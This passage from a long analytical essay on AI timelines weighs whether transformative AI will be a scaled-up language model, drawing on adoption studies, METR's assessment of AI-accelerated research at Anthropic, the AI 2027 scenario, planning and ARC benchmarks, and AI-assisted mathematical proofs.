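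The evidence for slow adoption mostly comes from weaker AI. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did worse on tasks outside them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. A study of the Danish labor market found minimal effects from AI through early 2024. These results are equally consistent with a long period of adjustment and with tools that weren't yet good enough.

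The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the second reading. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he calls economic diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities" and quotes Byrnes, who says that however skilled, experienced immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately, AGI will be able to do it too. Patel expects AGI in the next decade or two.

The comparison works well for office jobs but badly for much else. A skilled foreign surgeon may wait years for a license, and even a large number of brilliant immigrants couldn't open a chip factory in a month. Byrnes expects AGI to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as people do, but this is only a partial answer because someone would still have to manufacture enough robots.

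His distinction between the two kinds of AI also gives a technical reason to expect slow adoption of language models. He says that developers who wanted a language model to run a restaurant would probably collect emails and files from successful restaurants or build a simulated restaurant for training, which is often slow, expensive or impossible. A human-like system would learn on the job. Greenblatt agrees the difference is real but doesn't expect it to matter much, because AI systems could do the preparation themselves.

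Suppose AI has its effects d years after it becomes capable of them. If language models are the route, the chance of transformation by date t is then the chance that they were capable enough by t − d. If d is ten years for every kind of system, the earlier example's figures for 2030 (0.6 for language models and 0.1 for anything else) apply to 2040 instead. The ratio is still 6, so the association between date and system is the same but ten years later. If the other system learns on the job and its d is only five years, its chance by 2040 is the chance that it was capable enough by 2035, which is 0.3, and the ratio falls to 2.

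Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. Sarma and colleagues list calls for pauses and moratoriums among the forces that could delay transformation regardless of what the technology can do. A limit on very large training runs would mainly affect language models. If it cut their chance of success by 2035 from 0.8 to 0.3 and left the alternatives at 0.3, the arrival of transformative AI by 2035 would no longer be evidence for either. A stricter limit would make early arrival evidence for a new paradigm.

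Byrnes has a similar worry. He expects researchers trying to replace language models to present themselves as allies of people campaigning for a pause, since neither group likes language models. But if Greenblatt is right that a new method will first need a big cluster, a limit on computing power would hold back that method as well as language models.

### What each combination does to the formula

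The next table applies the formula to all four combinations, with invented numbers for 2035.

| Forecaster's view | P(L) | F_L | F_N | Chance of arrival by 2035 | Chance it is LLM-like if it arrives by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, LLM-like | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% | 91% |
| Early, not LLM-like | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 72% | 22% |
| Late, LLM-like | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 89% |
| Late, not LLM-like | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40% | 40% |

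Someone who expects a new paradigm soon learns almost nothing about the system from an early date, because they expect both routes to be quick. Their probability that it will be a language model rises only from 20 to 22 percent. Someone who expects language models to transform the world slowly would be surprised by an early date, but would mostly conclude that adoption had been faster than expected. An early date matters most to someone who expects a new paradigm late, because their probability for language models doubles.

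If a survey reached only people who expect transformative AI soon from something other than a language model and people who expect it late from a language model, it would find the reverse of the usual association between short timelines and expecting a language model.

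## When language models help to build their successor

Someone who expects a new paradigm soon may be picturing the same future as someone who expects a scaled-up language model soon. Both would be partly right if language models took over AI research in 2028 and then found a different kind of system that became superintelligent in 2030.

For transformative AI to arrive early by this route, language models have to be good at AI research, but they don't have to become superintelligent themselves, run a restaurant, or learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. Even if Byrnes is right that language models will always lack some ability, that would block this route only if AI research requires that ability.

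### From writing code to having ideas

AI research involves having an idea, choosing an experiment to test it, writing the code and running the experiment. Language models are most advanced at writing the code, but automating only one kind of work speeds up research by a limited amount. If coding takes a fraction c of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes at most 1/(1 − c) times as fast, which is about 1.67 times when c is 40 percent.

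If AI systems can start experiments, monitor them and fix whatever breaks, a company can run more experiments until all its chips are in use. After that, more labor helps only if it gets more out of each experiment, so the ability to choose good experiments becomes more valuable. That ability is hard to train because the reward may come months later or be misleading. For example, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning looked much less promising on a small model than on a large one.

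Training AI systems to come up with new ideas is even harder, but many of the ideas that improve AI are small. The argument fails at this step if small ideas run out before AI systems can produce big ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex code for inference, the running of finished models. So the parts of AI research are not being automated in a neat order, and some kinds of coding are proving harder to automate than monitoring an experiment.

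The rise from 23 to 46 percent is hard to interpret because staff choose which tasks to give the agents. The figures understate progress if staff delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if staff have learned which tasks suit the agents. A two-to-four-hour task is also only part of a project. An agent that succeeded at 79 percent of such tasks would complete 20 in a row less than 1 percent of the time, unless something caught its mistakes. People currently do much of this checking, and OpenAI describes them as still central to AI development.

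### The methods that AI systems invent in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this whole process at a fictional company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain's model at the start of 2027, Agent-2, never stops training on new data, a form of continual learning. Thousands of copies help the company's researchers make two more advances by March. One lets a model feed its internal numerical states back into itself, so that it can think at length and remember things without writing its thoughts as text. The other lets a model spend a lot of computing power on a hard task, trains it to produce equally good answers quickly, and then repeats both steps with the improved model.

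The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder. It makes algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research. By September Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human and raises the speed-up to about 50-fold, limited mainly by computing power for experiments. If people without AI help needed five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, a constant fourfold speed-up would reduce that to 15 months. In the scenario it takes about six months, because the speed-up keeps growing.

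AI 2027 is probably the best-known account of language models leading to superintelligence within a few years, but in the ending where the company races ahead, the superintelligence, Agent-5, isn't a language model. The systems before it all extend language models. Agent-4 then figures out how its own network works and replaces much of it with cleaner algorithms, which makes Agent-5 in some ways closer to optimized code than to a neural network.

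The scenario shows how the links could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029.

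### Small improvements and departures

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes more explicitly between extending a paradigm and leaving it. The report describes ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as a system more capable than large organizations of people. It discusses four pathways from AGI to ASI, which can happen at the same time: scaling, paradigm shifts, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it.

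Scaling develops whatever paradigm produced AGI, while a paradigm shift departs from it. A collective can consist of many copies of an existing model, so it doesn't require a new way of learning. Recursive improvement is defined by AI's role in doing the research, not by what the research finds, so it could speed up any of the other three. It can also start long before AI research is fully automated. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models are already helping to create better training data for the next generation.

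They estimate that better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 a year, rising investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. The combined factor is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Most of the gain from algorithms has come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If automated research only doubled the pace of these small changes, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold. Transformative AI could therefore arrive much earlier without a new paradigm.

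But Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm may equally well reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Automated researchers would then use up the small improvements faster, and would get further only if they found a different approach.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the test scores of released and unreleased models. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or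 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR offers as possible explanations that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

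How clearly AI R&D appears to be accelerating depends a lot on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the acceleration had been obvious for some time. But he concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. New training methods are an obvious candidate. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models are unlikely to explain all of METR's result, though.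 Anthropic released its first one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so METR's baseline already includes about eight months of them.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

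Even so, a doubling would mean that researchers were working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from algorithms and from training compute. If algorithms contribute a growth rate g_s and compute contributes g_c, and only algorithms speed up, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve

2 + g_c/g_s

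times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. The growth rates in *From AGI to ASI* give about 3.2.

Improving algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labor, so working two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the remaining ones take more work, so Cotra arrives at a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12. If labor mattered less and output were proportional to its cube root, the same speed-up would take 8 to 27 times the labor.

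These numbers apply to people working with AI. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described signs that it soon might. The evidence that language models make researchers more productive is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they produce important ideas on their own.

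### From a speed-up to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

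They first convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. This is consistent with attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's plausible range. In AI 2027, the pace doesn't reach 1.7 until about five months later.

The speed-up brings the forecast date forward in two ways. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI is already better at research than he had realized, which means less remains to be done, and that it is improving faster, which means the rest will take less time. An error in the 1.7 figure would distort both.

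Even with Kokotajlo's settings, Lifland and colleagues' August model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 percent. They therefore kept only the simulated futures with such a speed-up and checked when a superhuman researcher arrived in those. They also extrapolated several trends without the full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
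| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's shares of tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of AI's effect on their work, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The February date is the most fragile. Filtering the runs treats the 1.7 speed-up as a fact, whereas METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller one. Suppose we trusted the model's 4 percent, and an assessment like METR's would report a speed-up this large three times in four if it were real and one time in ten if it weren't. The chance that it was real would then be only about a quarter. The forecasters concluded instead that their model had been wrong, and looked for reasons why. This is sensible, because a model built before anyone had seen Anthropic's data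 doesn't deserve that much trust. But it leaves less reason to rely on the same model to predict what happens next. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because they were then selecting runs in which the speed-up grows more slowly.

The simpler extrapolations are better support for a 2027 date because most of them arrive at it without assuming that automation will speed up progress any further. They still depend heavily on one company's data and on what its staff say.

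Davidson agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. He traces a loop from better models to more research labor, from labor to total research effort, and from effort back to better models. We can write the condition for acceleration as

ab > β

where AI research labor grows as software quality to the power a, research effort grows as labor to the power b, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If b is one half and β is 1, each doubling of software quality has to more than quadruple the labor.

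The METR report led Davidson to raise his estimate of a substantially. He adjusted b less, because a shortage of computing power could still hold research back later. Some algorithms may also work only at scales that nobody can yet afford, so software might not improve for long without larger training runs. Even if the loop isn't strong enough to keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

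### Whether faster research leads out of the paradigm

None of these measurements shows AI systems finding a new paradigm. The benchmarks measure performance on tasks with clear answers, and past gains in algorithms came mostly from small changes. A company with a hundred thousand automated researchers might get many small changes to a language model rather than a new paradigm, and it would have good commercial reasons to want that.

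Alexander's rule of thumb, counting from the transformer, gives an 18 percent chance of another advance of that size within two years. If automated research made ten years' worth of ordinary progress in those two years, the chance would be 53 percent. But if automation sped up only improvements within the current paradigm, the chance would still be 18 percent, however fast language models improved.

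The best reply is that inventing a paradigm takes a lot of ordinary work as well as new ideas. Most of the wait for earlier advances came after somebody had the main idea. Language models already write code and run experiments for researchers, including those with unorthodox ideas. If one of those researchers uses them to test in a year what used to take ten, language models will have helped to build their successor without having thought of it. Language models may also come up with ideas themselves. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-constructed proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time. Constructing that proof took more than routine coding, though a promising research direction can't be checked the way a proof can.

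The reply is more convincing for some new paradigms than for others. If the next one shows modest gains early and improves with engineering, as Greenblatt expects, automated researchers could notice the gains and pursue them. Byrnes expects no such early signs. At his low estimate of training costs, about $13,000 a run, $200 million would pay for a search of some 15,000 attempts. But without early signs, a search guided by test scores would discard the right method along with the wrong ones, unless the researchers, human or automated, could see why it was worth continuing.

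### What an early date supports

Separating the routes shows what we could infer if superintelligence arrived by 2030. Take 200 possible futures, with invented numbers:

| Route | Futures | Chance of superintelligence by 2030 | Arrivals by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models automate AI research, and superintelligence is LLM-like | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Language models automate AI research, and superintelligence is something else | 50 | 40% | 20 |
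| Language models never automate AI research | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Before we know the date, there is a 50 percent chance that language models automate the research and a 25 percent chance that superintelligence is LLM-like. Given arrival by 2030, these rise to 90 percent and 50 percent. The early date mostly rules out the third route, in which people have to develop a new paradigm without automated researchers. It is weak evidence about which of the other two routes we are on, because both are fast for the same reason, which is that language models automate the research. Greenblatt also gives automation by language models a higher probability (65 percent) than a language-model superintelligence (30 percent), as he must, since the second outcome involves the first.

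The gap between these two probabilities depends on how quickly automated researchers could find and build a successor. If the second route had only a 10 percent chance of delivering by 2030, a superintelligence that arrived by then would be 71 percent likely to be LLM-like and 86 percent likely to have started with language models. The gap is smaller for the very earliest dates. If superintelligence arrived a few months after the first superhuman AI researcher, there would be little time to train anything radically different, unless the automated researchers worked as fast as they do in AI 2027.

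## Evidence about what language models can do moves both beliefs

So far we have taken as given P(L), the forecaster's probability that transformative AI will be a scaled-up language model. In practice, when people learn what language models can and can't do, they revise P(L) and usually their timelines too.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 LessWrong essay, ties AI timelines to whether language models are capable of general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thought that also works in unfamiliar situations. It argues that dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away if language models lack this ability, a hundredfold increase in scale would not fix the problem, and tools and surrounding software cannot compensate for it. The reasoning is that an AI that cannot manage simple planning tasks could hardly carry out a complex plan such as a coup.

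Some invented numbers show how one finding moves both beliefs. Let g be the probability that language models can gain the missing ability. Suppose a forecaster would give L 80 percent if they can and 20 percent if they can't, so that

P(L) = 0.2 + 0.6g

The earlier example put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 0.6 if transformative AI is a language model and 0.1 if it is anything else. With those numbers, the total chance of arrival by then is 0.2 + 0.3g. If g is 0.5, P(L) is 50 percent and the chance of arrival is 35 percent. A test result that is three times as likely if language models can gain the ability raises g to 0.75, which raises P(L) to 65 percent and the chance of arrival to about 43 percent. An equally strong result in the other direction lowers g to 0.25, which lowers P(L) to 35 percent and the chance of arrival to about 28 percent.

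Evidence that language models are limited pushes the expected date later only if progress on other kinds of AI remains slow. One reader of the essay argued that if language models lack some key ingredient, a smaller system that has it could compete with them, so powerful AI might arrive sooner than the trend suggests.

### Stacking blocks

The author's evidence against general reasoning in language models came from a test of planning trips and meetings, a test of stacking blocks, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of colored grids. The planning test was no longer convincing after a reader found mistakes in its problems. For example, one problem described a 14-day trip with 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik, which adds up only if each travel day counts for two cities.

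The blocks test comes from PlanBench, which researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022. The model reads a description of some stacked blocks and has to list the moves that produce a new arrangement. The disguised version keeps the same problems but replaces the usual names for moves and positions with unrelated words. A system that can plan should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on similar examples in its training text should fail on the disguised one.

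Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran both versions on 600 problems with three to five blocks. These are some of the results when models got no worked example:

| Model | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 34.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The two Llama models differ mainly in size, though the larger one is from a slightly later version. It was much better at the plain problems but solved only five of the 600 disguised ones. No earlier language model solved 5 percent of the disguised problems, even with a worked example. GPT-4 solved only 10 percent when the researchers also told it how to translate the strange words back.

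One possible explanation was unreliability, since small errors add up over many steps, as the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had pointed out. With a 5 percent chance of error at each step, a model completes a 15-step task only 46 percent of the time (0.95^15). Cutting the error rate to 1 percent raises this to 86 percent, so further scaling might be enough. But if a plan has ten steps, a drop from 62.6 to 5 percent success means that changing the words raised the error rate per step from under 5 percent to about 26 percent. Unreliability doesn't explain that increase.

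The low scores partly reflected how confusing the disguise's wording was. The essay's author complained that it was unnatural English, since one object could "feast" another. Another version used random strings of letters and digits, which most people would find nearly incomprehensible.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which solved more than half of the disguised problems and 37.3 percent of a set disguised with random strings, on which earlier models had scored zero. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), published that November by the same author, reversed the earlier essay's position. It argues that everyone should move toward expecting language models to scale straight to AGI, and therefore toward shorter timelines.

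The author had given a 65 percent chance that the current architecture, with tools and surrounding software, would become able to do original AI research, and raised this to 80 percent. This moved the odds from about 1.9:1 to 4:1, which is the change expected from evidence about twice as likely if this happens as if it doesn't.

But the 80 percent includes tools and other software, so it doesn't support a prediction that scaling language models will be enough on its own. The author's probability that unaided language models would be the first to solve 85 percent of the ARC puzzles, ahead of hybrid systems, rose only from 10 to 20 percent. ARC also gave weaker evidence that o1's new training helped. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) appeared under the line "New ideas still needed." According to the reversal, o1-preview scored 21.2 percent on the public puzzles, barely more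 than the 21 percent scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model.

On larger block problems, which needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 24 percent. It recognized 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54 of the others. A conventional planning program solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

### Whether o1 was still a language model

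Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a large reasoning model rather than conclude that language models could plan after all. They described earlier models as "approximate retrievers" and o1 as an approximate reasoner, "fundamentally different in nature". They guessed that OpenAI had trained it somewhat as DeepMind trained AlphaGo, with steps of written reasoning in place of moves on a board. The essay's author thought Valmeekam and colleagues were moving the goalposts.

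The result counts against the view that the original recipe only needs to be scaled up, because OpenAI got the improvement by adding reinforcement learning and letting the model reason at length. It supports the broader view that transformative AI will be LLM-like, which allows for both additions. Someone who used to think that language models can't plan, and now thinks that reasoning models can, should therefore expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, even if they use "LLM" only for the older systems.

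*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same laboratory, also recommends combining a language model with a separate checker. The model proposes a plan, a conventional program tests it, and the model tries again until a plan passes. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this method had already solved 82 percent of a subset of the plain block problems without o1. The checker, rather than the language model, guarantees that any plan that passes is correct.

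By 2026, models no longer needed the checker to do well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later revised to include 2026 models, tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models could reason at length but had no tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best conventional planner solved 234, with one processor core and a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

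When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Recalling similar tasks from its training can't explain much of this success. The model often recognized the underlying problem in four of the eight domains and never in the other four, yet in each group it solved just seven fewer tasks than with the original names.

This is better evidence for language models than the o1 result, because the tasks were harder and the disguise made little difference. It doesn't show that more pretraining would have been enough, since the gains came with models trained to reason.

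The essay's author eventually considered the question settled. *General Reasoning in LLMs* estimates an 80 percent chance that language models will reach AGI if nothing unexpected, such as a shortage of data or chips, interrupts progress. AGI here means doing the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as most people do.

### Missing ideas or fixable flaws

Other skeptics doubted language models' ability to come up with new ideas more than their ability to plan. In July 2025 two AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski began the debate with about a 50 percent chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by the end of the decade, though his median depends on whom he has talked to recently. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4 percent.

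In a 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen estimated a 3 to 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45 percent chance that it would arrive in the 45 years after that. His median was about 2075. He warned that he had almost no idea how much more people would need to understand before they could build AGI.

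He argues that a strong mind probably requires several ideas about learning and thinking, and that we have little evidence that researchers have found them all. Being unable to name an obstacle doesn't show that the ideas they have are enough. Natural selection acted on whole lifetimes, whereas developers mostly train models on short tasks with clear scores. The training text also leaves out most of the false starts and discarded thoughts behind people's discoveries.

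Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a child who works out what a chair is and later learns the word. A language model learns mainly from how other people have used the word, so its ability to talk sensibly about chairs doesn't show that it could have come up with the concept. People who saw models hold fluent conversations rightly concluded that the models were surprisingly general. In his view, they should also have concluded that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought.

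Demski agreed that the models of the time were bad at novel work and needed far more data than people do, but he doubted that either flaw was fundamental. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models, but Demski thought a larger effort could do better. The BabyLM results weaken the claim that transformers can't learn from a human-sized body of text, but GPT-2 could do hardly any of the creative work they were arguing about.

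Demski's main evidence was that companies had changed their training methods twice in less than two years. A model trained only to predict text is limited to roughly the level of the people who wrote the text. OpenAI added human feedback for ChatGPT in 2022, which raised that limit to what people can recognize as better. The reinforcement learning introduced with o1 in 2024 raised it to whatever a program can check.

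Someone at an earlier live debate had compared this to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for each flaw Benson-Tilsen named but should expect more flaws that nobody had thought of yet. Demski answered that developers can keep trying until something works, and that they don't have to fix everything themselves if language models become good enough to take over part of the research.

*Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes progress as piecemeal but denies that it will lead to AGI within a few years. If developers fix flaws one at a time, AGI could arrive early or late, depending on how many flaws remain and how quickly they are fixed.

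Demski became less confident when he counted the changes of method. The two so far had come about two years apart, so he expected only one or two more before AI could speed up the research substantially. If companies only increased computing power, 568-fold by July 2030, he put the chance of superintelligence at no more than 10 percent. His final estimate was about a 30 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030. At most a third of that could come from scaling alone, so even on the optimistic side, an early date depended mostly on changes in training.

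Benson-Tilsen still wanted to know why one or two more changes would be enough. He named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up with many interesting mathematical concepts on their own, do insightful science on their own, and match their current performance with 1/300 of the training data. He rejected Demski's suggestion of a benchmark like ARC because benchmarks favor short tasks with clear answers.

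### Puzzles and proofs in 2026

ARC scores then rose quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 solved 3 percent of the second version of the puzzles. The third version consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. The November scores below come from two posts by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

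| Test | Earlier score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | none | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The same OpenAI model gained almost 30 points from a different setup, so its perfect score supports the "language model plus other parts" view. The 79 percent score is better evidence of what the model itself can do, and it is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2024 claim that language models, however large, could never solve novel problems. That score doesn't show how much of the performance came from larger models and how much from reinforcement learning, perhaps on similar games.

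In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalize much beyond tasks with easily checked answers, and that no known method would lead to AGI. He expected somebody to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and guessed that this would take 5 to 15 years. He didn't expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid.

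On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is about as hard as solving them exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

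In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, another post by Mowshowitz, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

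*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, make up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

Mathematics isn't solved, but it is much closer than Ruthenis expected, so by his own condition his other predictions need to be reconsidered. They may still be right, because proofs are the kind of work that a program can check. Ruthenis also doubted that faster proving would produce new paradigms even in mathematics, and in both famous cases people had already chosen the question.

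Benson-Tilsen's prediction about mathematical concepts now looks weaker because, if Moshkovitz is right, an AI system produced at least one important new construction. But Benson-Tilsen said "many" and "on its own". The Riemann proof doesn't meet the second condition, because Alpöge guided the early work. None of these results tests Benson-Tilsen's prediction about learning from 300 times less data.

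The proofs also depended on more than a language model. The systems had other parts, such as Lean, which can reject a bad argument, and Alpöge helped choose the approach. But the language model did much of the inventing, since Lean can't supply a missing idea and no blind search would find a 17-million-line proof.

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

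This is a good reason to raise F_L, the chance of an early arrival if language models are the route. It is a weaker reason to raise P(L), because models could still lack an ability the tests don't cover. Revenue is a broader test, because customers pay for useful work. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it reached $100 billion by July.

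### What the skeptics say now

The day after OpenAI released its proofs, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had said almost nothing about how it produced them. Nobody outside the company knew how often the system failed, what data OpenAI had trained it on, or whether Lean checked finished proofs or helped the system improve them over many rounds. Marcus thought the system might be a real step toward AGI, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever."

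Marcus's questions matter for the architecture, because a system that needs Lean at every step may be of little use where no such checker exists. But the more dismissive possibility he raises is hard to reconcile with other results, since language models also improved enormously at planning and at unfamiliar games in the same period without using Lean. Programs can check plans and score games too, however, so the progress may still be limited to tasks that a program can check. METR's November finding that models' designs for new AI evaluations weren't useful supports Marcus's doubts more strongly than any result in mathematics counts against them.

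LeCun's objection concerns the physical world. In his 2022 plan for human-level AI, he argued that predicting the next item works well for text because a model can assign a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary. But video is continuous and much of its detail is unpredictable, so no model can list every possible next frame. He wants a system to predict a simplified description of what will happen instead. He also noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need far more practice.

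Success at proofs and puzzles hardly affects LeCun's argument. Language models can already control some robots, so the important evidence now is how much training they need for an unfamiliar machine or task. If they need little, his argument is much weaker. If AI could automate most intellectual work but robots still needed a different method, he could be right about robots but wrong about when AGI will arrive, at least on definitions that exclude physical work.

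Some forecasts of later AGI don't depend on language models lacking an ability. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord says AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and he doubts that AI systems improving their successors will set off an intelligence explosion. He still recommends preparing both for AGI next year and for AGI after 2040.

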